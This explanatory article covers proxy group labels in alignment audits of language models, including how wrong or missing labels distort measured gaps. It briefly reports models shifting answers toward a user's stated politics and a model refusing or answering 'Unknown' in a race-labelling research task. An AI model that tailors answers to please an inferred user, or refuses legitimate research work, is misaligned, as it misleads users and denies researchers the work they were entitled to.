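# Proxy labels for demographic and ideological groups in model alignment audits

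## What an alignment audit measures and where group labels enter

An alignment audit tests how closely an AI model's outputs match different groups of people, or how evenly the outputs treat those groups. Researchers mostly audit large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often compare political, racial or gender groups. A typical finding is that a model is closer to liberals than to conservatives. This is a claim about the two groups as well as the model, so its truth depends on whom the auditors counted as a liberal.

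Auditors can rarely look up which group a person belongs to. There is no register of liberals, and a collection of social media posts seldom includes the authors' race or gender. So auditors attach a group label, a record that assigns a person, or a text by that person, to a group. A label inferred from something other than the membership itself, such as a surname or the news links somebody shared, is a proxy label. Auditors check how good a proxy is by comparing it with a reference label, usually what people say about themselves in a survey or the party on their voter registration, though reference labels also have errors.

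Closeness in this sense describes a model without rating it as good or bad. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and her team, introduced the survey-based audit OpinionQA. Santurkar warned in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) that the audit's dataset "is not a benchmark that should be optimized".

### The audit as a chain

An audit runs through six steps. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, went through all of them in a form that is easy to follow:

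1. Choose the groups. They chose Democrats and Republicans in the United States.
2. Label people. They took the party recorded for each member of the American Trends Panel, a standing group of survey respondents run by the Pew Research Center. People who merely lean toward a party count as belonging to it.
3. Collect the people's opinions, texts or ratings. Here these were the panel's answers to 1,540 multiple-choice questions from 2017 to 2021.
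4. Collect the model's outputs. Six models answered the same questions in April 2026.
5. Compute a score for each group. For every question they measured how far the model's answers lay from the Democrats' answers, and how far from the Republicans'.
6. Compare the scores. Each model was closer to the Democrats on a majority of questions, between 57% and 63% of them depending on the model.

Labels of real people enter at the second step, and the last two steps depend on them. If the panel's party records misclassified some respondents, the reported distances would change even though the models' answers stayed the same.

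An audit can score a model against the whole population without group labels. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, computed both whole-population and group scores for seven reward models, which score candidate answers during a language model's training. Against all participants in one dataset taken together, the scores ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. How high a score was depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, the ranking of groups was fairly stable across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). Claims about bias between groups rest on that ranking or on the gap between two groups' scores, and both require group labels.

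An auditor who splits conservatives by age, sex and region gets more specific groups but noisier scores, even with perfect labels, because each group has fewer respondents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models with respondents to an international values survey, notes that 15 respondents give a less stable picture of a group's answers than 350 do.

### Three designs

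Törnberg and Schimmel compared a model with a group's answers. A similar design compares a model with a group's writing. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the emotional tone of tweets generated by 36 models with that of tweets by liberal and conservative Twitter users. Both designs measure the model against what the labelled people said or wrote. Those people never need to interact with the model, and their answers or posts may be years older than it is.

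Other auditors ask people to rate a model's answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions and asked which way the answers slanted. On 18 of the questions, both self-identified Republicans and self-identified Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, but the Republicans saw a stronger slant. Both groups were rating text written by models, so a gap like this reflects the raters' standards as well as the models' words.

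Developers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to rate whether a conversation is safe. They can compare a model's ratings with those of human annotators to find out whose judgements it reproduces. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model preserves the judgements that annotators share, and applies it to safety ratings from annotators in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, which would have gone unnoticed without a label identifying that group. Averages can also hide the effect of telling a model judge which demographic profile to adopt. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), this seemed to have little effect on average because it moved the judge closer to some groups and further from others. With no profile,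 the judges tended to agree with White, college-educated annotators.

The remaining design compares how a model treats members of different groups, usually with users the auditor has invented. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave two models the same requests for career advice and changed only the demographic description of the person asking. Refusals were equally common across identities, but tone still differed. The cue can also be less explicit. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers differed with the politics the model had inferred.

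In an audit with invented users, the auditor writes the group label into the prompt, so no real person can be mislabeled. The model may still miss the cue that the auditor meant to send, which is more likely with a first name than with a statement such as "I am a woman." If the auditor uses logs of real users instead, someone has to label those users, and the labels can be wrong.

The designs should be kept separate because the same model can give different results under each. In a second experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added a short preface to each in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A preface from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. So a model can be closer to Democrats when the asker states no identity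 and still shift toward Republicans when the asker claims to be a Republican. "Closer to Democrats" is a fair summary of the comparison with partisans' answers, but it could be a badly wrong prediction of what a Republican user will see.

### Means and distances

In every design, the score takes one of two forms. The simpler is a difference in means. Each person or response gets a number, such as a slant rating, a politeness score, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The auditor averages these numbers within each group and subtracts one average from the other. This method suits audits of ratings and treatment, where every case yields one number.

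An average doesn't show how opinions are spread. If half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a model that always picks the middle option has the same average as the group, even though nobody in the group chose that answer. Auditors who compare a model's answers with a group's therefore usually measure the distance between the two distributions, meaning the share of answers each option receives.

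Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. Moving answers from "strongly agree" to "agree" therefore adds less to the distance than moving the same share to "strongly disagree". Jensen-Shannon distance does not depend on how many steps apart the options are. It is calculated by averaging the two distributions into a midpoint and finding the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another) of each from that midpoint. The distance is the square root of the average of these two divergences. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option.

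For example, suppose a model always chooses the first of three options, one group always chooses the second, and another group always chooses the third. Both groups are at a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1 from the model, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 2 respectively.

The choice of measure should depend on whether the answer options are ordered, and Elle accordingly used Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon for unordered ones. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, judged that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are properly ordered. For a set such as "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference", the Wasserstein distance depends on the order in which the auditor lists the options. For unordered questions, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation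 distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

To turn a distance into a score on which higher means closer, auditors divide it by the largest value it can take and subtract the result from one. On a scale with N equally spaced options the largest Wasserstein distance is N − 1, so

score = 1 − W / (N − 1).

Take a question with three ordered options, and suppose for now that every label is correct:

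| | First option | Middle option | Last option | Wasserstein distance from the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Matching the model's answers to group A's requires moving 0.1 of them two steps, from the first option to the last, so the distance is 0.2. For group B, 0.4 of the answers must move the same two steps, so the distance is 0.8. Dividing each distance by N − 1, which is 2, and subtracting the result from one gives 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, a gap of 0.3 in favour of group A.

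If the options count as 1, 2 and 3, the means are 1.5 for the model, 1.7 for A and 2.3 for B. The differences from the model are again 0.2 and 0.8, because all the movement goes in one direction. When answers have to move in both directions, the Wasserstein distance exceeds the difference in means. The Jensen-Shannon scores are about 0.88 and 0.58, which by coincidence gives nearly the same gap. All these numbers depend on the people in row A belonging to group A. If the row includes some members of B, it shifts toward B's answers.

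### What a label is supposed to capture

"Really belong" needs a definition, and for political groups at least four are in use.

Party registration is an official entry on a state's voter roll, but only 30 states and the District of Columbia offered it, according to Pew Research Center's *What voter files can tell us about trends in party registration* (2018). Some people register with a party just to vote in its primary, and others change their minds and never update the record. In 2015, registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans in West Virginia by 21 percentage points, a year before Donald Trump won the state by more than 40 points.

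Party identification is the answer people give when a pollster asks which party they consider themselves part of. Pollsters then ask those who choose neither party which one they lean toward. Pew Research Center's *Party affiliation* explains that Pew normally groups these leaners with the party's declared supporters because they hold similar views. Including leaners makes both groups much larger. In the 2025 data behind Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, 27% of adults called themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans. With leaners included, the figures were 47% and 42%.

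Party registration and party identification agree for most people. In Pew's 2018 comparison, 86% of registered Democrats and 92% of registered Republicans identified with or leaned toward their party. Both measures serve as reference labels, so a proxy can look more or less accurate depending on which one the auditor checks it against.

Party is an imperfect proxy for ideology, meaning where people place themselves between liberal and conservative. Gallup found that 59% of Democrats call themselves liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative, so even a dataset that identified Democrats without error would be wrong about two people in five if used as a list of liberals. Party is a more accurate proxy for Republicans, 77% of whom call themselves conservative. The pattern is similar on an 11-point scale. *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* (Borelli, 2026) reports that 60% of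 Democrats and Democratic leaners put themselves left of centre and another 25% exactly in the middle, while 73% of Republicans and Republican leaners put themselves right of centre.

Positions on issues are the most specific of the four, and party predicts some of them better than others. Only 293 of the 1,540 questions that Törnberg and Schimmel used showed a gap between the parties above their threshold of 0.2. An audit about abortion that labels people by party compares the model with two parties that each contain people on both sides of the issue.

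Auditors easily switch between these definitions. He and colleagues inferred their users' ideology and then, in some prompts, replaced "liberal" and "conservative" with "Democrat" and "Republican" to reduce the effect of wording. In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, the asker was a "conservative Republican", but the benchmark was everyone who leans Republican. By Borelli's figures, about a quarter of that group is not right of centre, so a model that matched its answers perfectly to the asker's views might give more conservative answers than the benchmark group.

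Race similarly divides into the race people report for themselves and the race others perceive, so any figure for a proxy's accuracy applies only to the target it was measured against. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) describes a treatment audit in which invented library users signed their emails with names chosen to suggest a sex and a race or ethnicity. Many real people have a surname that suggests one race but identify with another, so the same names would mislabel some of them in an audit of what Black or Hispanic Americans think. This hardly matters for the library audit, because a model that sees only a name can react only to what the name suggests.

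The labels in use fall into six families:

| Family | What the auditor observes | What the label usually stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared news links | Which news websites a person links to | Liberal or conservative ideology |
| Followed accounts | Which politicians, media outlets or other accounts a person follows | Position on a left-right scale |
| Writing | The words of posts, comments or profiles | Ideology, party, gender or age |
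| Names and addresses | First name, surname, place of residence | Gender, race or ethnicity |
| Self-assignment | A statement in a profile, or a group the person chose to join | Whatever the person declares |
| Survey panels | Answers to a questionnaire | Party, ideology, race, gender and other traits |

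## How wrong and missing labels change a measured gap

A wrong label moves a person's score from their own group's average into the other group's. How much this changes the gap between the two groups depends on how many labels are wrong and whose they are. Missing labels can also change the gap, because the audit leaves out the people who lack them.

### Random errors shrink a difference in means

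Suppose an audit compares the mean scores of group 1 and group 0, whose true means are m1 and m0. Each label has a predictive value, v1 or v0, which is the share of people with that label who truly belong to the group. Suppose also that the error is non-differential, meaning that within each true group, mislabelling is unrelated to the outcome being audited. Liberals mislabelled as conservative, for example, then score the same on average as other liberals.

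Everyone labelled 1 is either a true member, with an average score of m1, or an outsider, with an average of m0. So each observed mean is a mixture:

mean of those labelled 1 = v1 × m1 + (1 − v1) × m0

mean of those labelled 0 = v0 × m0 + (1 − v0) × m1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (v1 + v0 − 1) × true gap.

The term in brackets is the attenuation factor. It is 1 when every label is right and 0 when the labels carry no information about the groups. If the labels are worse than chance, it is negative, and the measured gap has the opposite sign from the true gap.

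If two groups are equal in size and a method labels 78% of each correctly, as one method based on followed accounts roughly does, both predictive values are 0.78. The measured gap is then 0.56 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.6. Labeling 22% of people incorrectly shrinks the gap by 44% because the errors move both groups' averages toward each other.

The factor also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the error rates stay the same but group 1 makes up 300 of 1,000 people, the method correctly labels 234 of the 300 and wrongly gives the same label to 154 of the other 700. Of the 388 people labelled 1, 234 belong to group 1, a predictive value of 0.60. For the larger group, 546 of 612 labels are correct, a predictive value of 0.89. The factor falls to about 0.50.

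| Smaller group's share of the sample | Correct labels in each group | Predictive value, smaller group | Predictive value, larger group | Attenuation factor | A 10-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 78% | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.50 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

When a group makes up 5% of the sample, an audit measures only half of the true gap even if 95% of the labels are correct. Two audits that use the same labelling method on the same model can report gaps of 5.6 and 2.5 points solely because conservatives make up half of one dataset and a tenth of the other.

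With two groups, non-differential error multiplies the true difference in means by some factor, so it cannot create a difference where none exists. With three groups, it can create a gap between two groups that have the same true mean. Suppose liberals and moderates both average 0.6, conservatives average 0.3, and a fifth of the people labelled moderate are really conservatives. The observed mean for moderates drops to 0.54, which is 0.06 below the mean for liberals. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of workplace health studies, raises this problem as an objection to the common assumption that random misclassification always makes an effect look smaller.

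Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, isolated the mixing in records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for that voter's ZIP code, age and gender, then compared racial groups both by the race voters had reported and by race inferred from names and ZIP codes. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, and of those labelled White, 86% had reported being White, so the factor for these two groups is 0.60.

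The researchers then gave every voter the average premium of their true group, which removes any link between labelling errors and prices. The gap by inferred race was then $1.71. The two-group formula gives $1.59, and the remaining 12 cents comes from Asian, Hispanic and other voters whom the method had labelled Black or White.

### Distances between distributions

When an audit compares whole distributions of answers, mislabelling mixes the distributions in the same way. In the three-option example above, the model's answers were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), group A's were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and group B's were (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If both predictive values are 0.8, the measured distributions become (0.44, 0.3, 0.26) for people labelled A and (0.26, 0.3, 0.44) for people labelled B. The model's scores change from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.84 and 0.66, so the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.18, which is the original gap multiplied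 by the attenuation factor of 0.6.

The match is exact only because this model lies to one side of both groups. A model whose answers lie between theirs gives different results:

| Model's answers | Predictive values (A, B) | True scores (A, B) | Measured scores (A, B) | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.84, 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.38, 0.3, 0.32 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
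| 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.89 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.88 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the third row, the model is equally far from both groups. Mislabelling moves both groups' measured answers toward the middle, where the model already is, so the model looks closer to both groups than it is. An auditor who reports only the gap would not notice this error, but one who reports that "the model scores 0.91 with conservatives" would overstate how well it represents them. In the second row, mislabelling raises both scores by the same amount, so the gap stays at its correct value of 0.06. Dividing it by 0.6 to undo the attenuation would wrongly increase it to 0.10.

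The last row uses the predictive values from the 30/70 split, with A as the smaller group. A's labels are worse, so its measured answers move further toward the middle than B's. The model therefore appears 0.09 closer to A, even though there is no true gap and the errors are unrelated to anyone's answers. Random error can create a false gap when the measure is a difference in distances, though not when it is a difference in means between two groups. An auditor who finds a model surprisingly close to a small group should first check the predictive value of that group's label.

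For each answer option, the measured difference between the two groups' distributions is the true difference multiplied by the attenuation factor. Wasserstein distance and total variation distance depend only on these differences, so both shrink by exactly that factor. This raises the effective cut-off when auditors keep only the questions that divide the groups. With a factor of 0.6, a cut-off of 0.2 in total variation distance keeps only the questions on which the true distance exceeds 0.33.

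Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance, shrinks at least as much. The proof uses joint convexity, which means that if we mix the first members of several pairs of distributions in some proportions, and the second members in the same proportions, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average of the pairs' divergences, weighted by those proportions.

Let k be the attenuation factor, v1 + v0 − 1, and assume it is not negative. With A as group 1 and B as group 0, the two measured distributions are

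labelled A = (1 − v0) × A + (1 − v1) × B + k × A

labelled B = (1 − v0) × A + (1 − v1) × B + k × B

The first line adds up to v1 × A + (1 − v1) × B, as it should, and the second to (1 − v0) × A + v0 × B. Read down the columns, the two lines are mixtures of three pairs: A with A, B with B, and A with B. The divergence of a distribution from itself is zero, so only the last pair contributes, and

divergence(labelled A, labelled B) ≤ k × divergence(A, B).

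Mislabelling usually reduces the divergence by more than this bound implies. In the example, the divergence between A and B is 0.096 before mislabelling and 0.034 after, below the bound of 0.057. For small differences, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so mislabelling multiplies the divergence by about k squared and its square root, the distance, by about k.

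### Errors that follow the outcome

Differential error is mislabelling that is related to the audited outcome among members of the same true group. It can easily happen when the auditor infers the label from the same material that produces the score.

In a hypothetical audit, 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives write posts, half of each group angrily. The audit scores how well a model matches each writer's tone, and the model gets 0.8 with calm writers and 0.4 with angry ones. Both groups average 0.6, so the true gap is zero. But the auditor's text classifier associates anger with conservatives and labels 30% of the angry liberals as conservative.

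The wrong labels move 150 angry liberals into the conservative group. The group labeled liberal now has 500 calm and 350 angry writers, with a mean of 0.635. The group labeled conservative has the 1,000 real conservatives plus the 150 mislabeled liberals, with a mean of 0.574. The audit reports that the model is closer to liberals by 0.06, even though 92.5% of the labels are correct.

The same 150 errors have other effects if conservatives are more or less angry than liberals:

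| Angry share of conservatives | True mean, liberals | True mean, conservatives | True gap | Measured gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.56 | +0.04 | +0.10 | inflated |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.06 | created |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 | +0.03 | reversed |
| 32.5% | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0 | hidden |

A plus sign means that the model is closer to liberals. Nothing in the labelled data would tell the auditor which row applies.

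Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain in general terms why an accurate proxy can still bias a measured gap. The bias from treating a proxy as the truth is the average, over everyone, of each person's labelling error multiplied by how much their group membership affects the calculation. Accuracy measures only how often errors occur, so even accuracy above 90% doesn't show whether the errors fall on people with unusual scores.

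The clearest precedents come from lending. American credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they may not ask applicants their race, so regulators have inferred it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) examines why these inferences had tended to exaggerate racial disparities when non-differential error should have shrunk them.

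One of their examples has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the low-income one has the reverse. A lender approves everybody in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels all residents by their neighbourhood's majority finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Each label is correct for 70% of the people who receive it, and random errors at that rate would have reduced the measured gap to 16 points.

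In the other example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group at every income level, approving 80% of its members against 70% of the advantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% against 20% in the poor one. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. Using the same labels, the auditor measures a gap of 46 points. Part of the exaggeration again comes from differences between neighbourhoods, but the lender's preference adds to it because the disadvantaged people whom the auditor counts as advantaged are approved more often than their neighbours.

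Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting error in each group's mean. Collecting its terms gives a form that is easy to use. Let v be the predictive value of the group's label and s the share of true members who receive it, and call the true members with the right label the core. Then

error in the group's mean = (1 − v) × (mean of outsiders − mean of core) − (1 − s) × (mean of missed members − mean of core).

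Outsiders are people who carry a group's label but don't belong to the group, and missed members are people who belong but don't carry the label. In the anger example, everyone labelled liberal is a liberal (v = 1), but 15% of liberals lack the label (s = 0.85). These missed liberals average 0.4 and the correctly labelled liberals average 0.635, so the error in the liberal average is 0.15 × 0.235, or about +0.035. The conservatives have no missed members, but 13% of the people labelled conservative are outsiders. These outsiders average 0.4 and actual conservatives average 0.6, so the error in the conservative average is 0.13 × (−0.2), or about −0.026. The difference between the two errors is the false gap of 0.06.

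Mixing alone had cut the premium gap between Black and White voters from $2.66 to $1.71, but when Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums from the insurance records with the inferred labels, the gap rose to $3.42. ZIP code helped determine both the label and the premium. The method's errors also followed the racial makeup of ZIP codes, and the part of the errors that this did not explain still correlated with premiums. After adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the inferred labels still overstated the gap, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 by reported race.

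The same mechanism can affect an alignment audit whenever the input used to infer the label is also related to the score. Inferring a label from a post's wording, for example, is an obvious risk in an audit of tone, but a much smaller one in an audit of whether a model reads dates correctly.

### People without a label

Coverage is the share of the people under study to whom a method can give any label. If the labels are all correct but some are missing, the outsiders vanish from the formula and the error in a group's mean is just the mean of its labelled members minus the mean of all its members. The bias in the gap is the difference between the two groups in this quantity:

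bias = (labelled mean − full mean, group 1) − (labelled mean − full mean, group 0).

This is selection bias. It arises because the people whom a method can label differ from the rest of their group.

Suppose a method can label only committed partisans, perhaps because nobody else shares political news. Liberals and conservatives each number 1,000, and 400 in each group are committed. The model's scores are:

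| | Committed (labelled) | Others (unlabelled) | Whole group | Labelled minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| Conservatives | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

In this example, the true gap is 0.12, but the audit measures 0.30. Checking label accuracy or comparing coverage rates would not reveal the problem, because every label is right and coverage is 40% in both groups. Most people in the example see no difference in how the model treats the two sides.

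Low coverage doesn't distort the measured gap if the committed members of both groups differ from the rest of their group by the same amount in the same direction, because the two errors cancel. But on political scores, committed liberals and committed conservatives usually differ from the moderates in their own group in opposite directions, so the errors add up.

Within a group, the labelled mean minus the full mean equals the unlabelled share times the difference between the labelled and unlabelled means. For the conservatives that is 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.12. Raising coverage therefore reduces the bias proportionally, as long as the newly labelled people resemble those still missing. To estimate the bias, an auditor also needs some information about the unlabelled people, about whom the method provides the least.

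In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) separated the effects of wrong and missing labels using 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they knew. They had ten tools, including three language models, infer race from names and in some cases addresses. For each tool, they first calculated the gap using true labels for only the people it had labelled. Selection error is the difference between this gap and the true gap among all the voters. Misclassification error is the difference between the tool's own estimate and this gap, and the two errors add up exactly to the tool's total error.

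Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, refused or answered "Unknown" so often that it gave usable labels to only half of the voters in the four main racial groups. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but with Haiku's labels the difference was 10.3 years. Selection accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years, because Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than those in the full sample.

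Using another tool to fill in the labels Haiku left blank almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But it increased the error in the racial gap in Democratic registration, understating the true difference of 53 percentage points by 26 points instead of 19. The extra labels removed selection bias but added misclassification, so whether labelling the hard cases helps an auditor depends on the outcome being measured.

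Labelling only the confident cases also makes a method look more accurate than it is. The most accurate single tool in the study labelled 78.5% of voters correctly when it labelled all of them. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of its labels with the highest confidence, 94.1% of those were correct. Published accuracy figures therefore need to be reported with coverage, the share of people the method labelled.

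### Cutting a probability into a label

Many methods first produce a probability, such as a 70% chance that a user is conservative. Auditors then set a threshold and label users above it as conservative. They often exclude users who don't meet any group's threshold.

Labelling each person with their most likely group discards information even when the probabilities are perfect. If everyone in a neighbourhood has an 80% chance of being White, all of them are labelled White, including the roughly 20% who are not. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) found this undercount of people of colour in nearly every US state, and it was generally larger where the White majority was larger. In North Carolina, where the labels could be checked against voters' own answers, this labelling method explained a substantial part of the undercount, but inaccurate probabilities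 explained more.

A higher threshold for assigning a group label lets in fewer outsiders but misses more members, and the missed members may not be typical of the group. Chen and colleagues saw this in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where they inferred race only from the racial makeup of the applicant's census tract. As they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants without a label grew from 6.5% to 63%. The Black applicants who kept their label were increasingly those in heavily Black tracts, where lenders approved fewer loans, and the overestimate of the racial gap grew.

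The lowest threshold gave the smallest error because two opposite biases happened to offset each other. This doesn't justify using low thresholds in general, since the biases might not offset each other in other data. Without true labels, an auditor cannot tell which threshold is best and could choose one that gives the result they want.

The alternative that Chen and colleagues proposed is to keep everyone and count each person in both groups, weighted by the probability of belonging to each. A user with a 70% chance of being conservative counts as 0.7 of a conservative and 0.3 of a liberal. The group's mean becomes

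weighted mean = sum of (probability × score) / sum of probabilities.

If the probabilities are correct, only one source of bias remains:

bias in the group's mean = −(average covariance of membership and score among people with the same proxy information) / (group's share of the population).

The covariance is positive when, among people the labelling method cannot distinguish, members of the group score higher than non-members. The weighted mean is then too low. In the first lending example, everyone in a neighbourhood has the same chance of a loan, so the covariance is zero and weighting recovers the true gap of 40 points. In the second, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and weighting gives a gap of 18 points, which is above the true gap of 10 but much closer to it than 46.

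Whether weighting suits an alignment audit depends on what produces the score. If a model's only input is a post, and the probability of group membership given the whole post is correct, the weighted gap is correct because people with identical posts get the same treatment whatever their politics. If the score reflects people's own opinions, two users who share the same links may still answer differently because one is liberal and the other conservative. The score and group membership then covary even among users with the same links, and the weighted gap is smaller than the true gap.

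Weighting people by their group probabilities can shrink the measured gap more than hard labels do. In the example of two equal groups with non-differential error, if every person's probability of being in group 1 is either 0.78 or 0.22, assigning hard labels with a cutoff of 0.5 multiplies the true gap by 0.56. Weighting mixes the two already mixed averages again in the same proportions, which multiplies the gap by 0.56 a second time, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 3.1.

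Pipal and colleagues found this pattern for Democratic registration. Hard labels understated the gap between White and Black voters by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and probability weights by 58% to 81%. In the mortgage data, too, weighting understated the racial gaps, because in most census tracts lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the weighted estimate is necessarily biased if decisions discriminate by race between otherwise similar people, which is the case an auditor most wants to measure.

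Weighting still has a practical advantage, because its bias has a single cause and an auditor may know the likely direction from other evidence. If liberals probably score higher than conservatives who share the same links, the weighted gap is probably too small, so a large one is evidence of a large true gap. An auditor can't draw the same conclusion from a thresholded gap, because its errors can make it either too large or too small.

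### What a larger sample changes

A larger sample reduces random error, the chance variation in who ends up in the sample, but not systematic error. EFSA's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* notes that systematic error in epidemiological studies would remain even in an infinitely large sample. Every bias described above is systematic, including the shrinkage caused by random labelling errors.

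In the anger example, the true gap is zero. A sample of 2,000 writers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.044 to 0.079 for the measured gap, and a sample of 200,000 gives about 0.060 to 0.063. The larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Such narrow intervals are easy to get from social media data, but they measure only the uncertainty from sampling.

A larger sample does help an auditor who wants to know whether any gap exists and can assume that label errors are non-differential. According to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, with two groups and a simple test, such errors should make a real effect harder to detect but should not make false alarms more frequent. For a difference in means with an attenuation factor of 0.56, the audit needs about 3.2 times as many people (1 divided by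 0.56 squared) to detect a gap as reliably as it would with perfect labels. The larger sample does not remove the bias, so the estimate of a true 10-point gap will still settle at 5.6 points.

Collecting more information about each person can help in ways that adding more people does not. A longer posting history can raise the labels' predictive values, and with true labels for a random subsample, the auditor can estimate the errors and correct for them.

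## Labels from the news links people share

People who argue about politics online often link to news articles, and many news websites lean visibly left or right. Auditors can use this to label people. They start from a list that gives every website a domain score, a number placing it on a left-right scale. They collect a person's links, keep those that lead to websites on the list, and drop people who have too few. The person's score is the average:

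person's score = sum of the domain scores of the rated links / number of rated links

Finally, the auditors divide the scores into groups. If liberal sites count as −1 and conservative sites as +1, someone who shares three liberal links and one conservative link has an average score of −0.5, which counts as liberal under most cut-offs. The method is cheap, works on old posts and requires no contact with the people being labeled. But the auditors must choose the list of sites, the minimum number of links and the cut-offs, and a small change to any of these can move many people from one group to another.

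### Who scores the websites

Some lists come from editorial raters, who judge what a website publishes. Media Bias/Fact Check looks at the positions a site takes on subjects such as abortion, taxes and immigration. AllSides combines reviews by editors and panels with surveys of readers. These raters can disagree. Media Bias/Fact Check puts *The Economist* in the centre, while AllSides and another service, Ad Fontes Media, put it slightly to the left.

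Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs left, right, and center*, used 5,877 websites with political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The list has more right-wing than left-wing sites because readers can request ratings and mostly ask about right-leaning ones. A small right-wing site is therefore probably more likely to be rated than an equally small left-wing one, which makes the people who link to it easier to label.

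An audience-based score rates a news site by the politics of the people who share its articles. In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) used the 9% of American Facebook users who stated a political affiliation in their profile. They placed the most common affiliations on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), averaged them over the people who shared each article, and then averaged the article scores for each website. Fox News scored +0.80 and the Huffington Post −0.65. Bakshy and colleagues stress that the scores describe a site's audience and not the slant of its articles, so they suit an auditor who wants to infer people's politics from the links they post.

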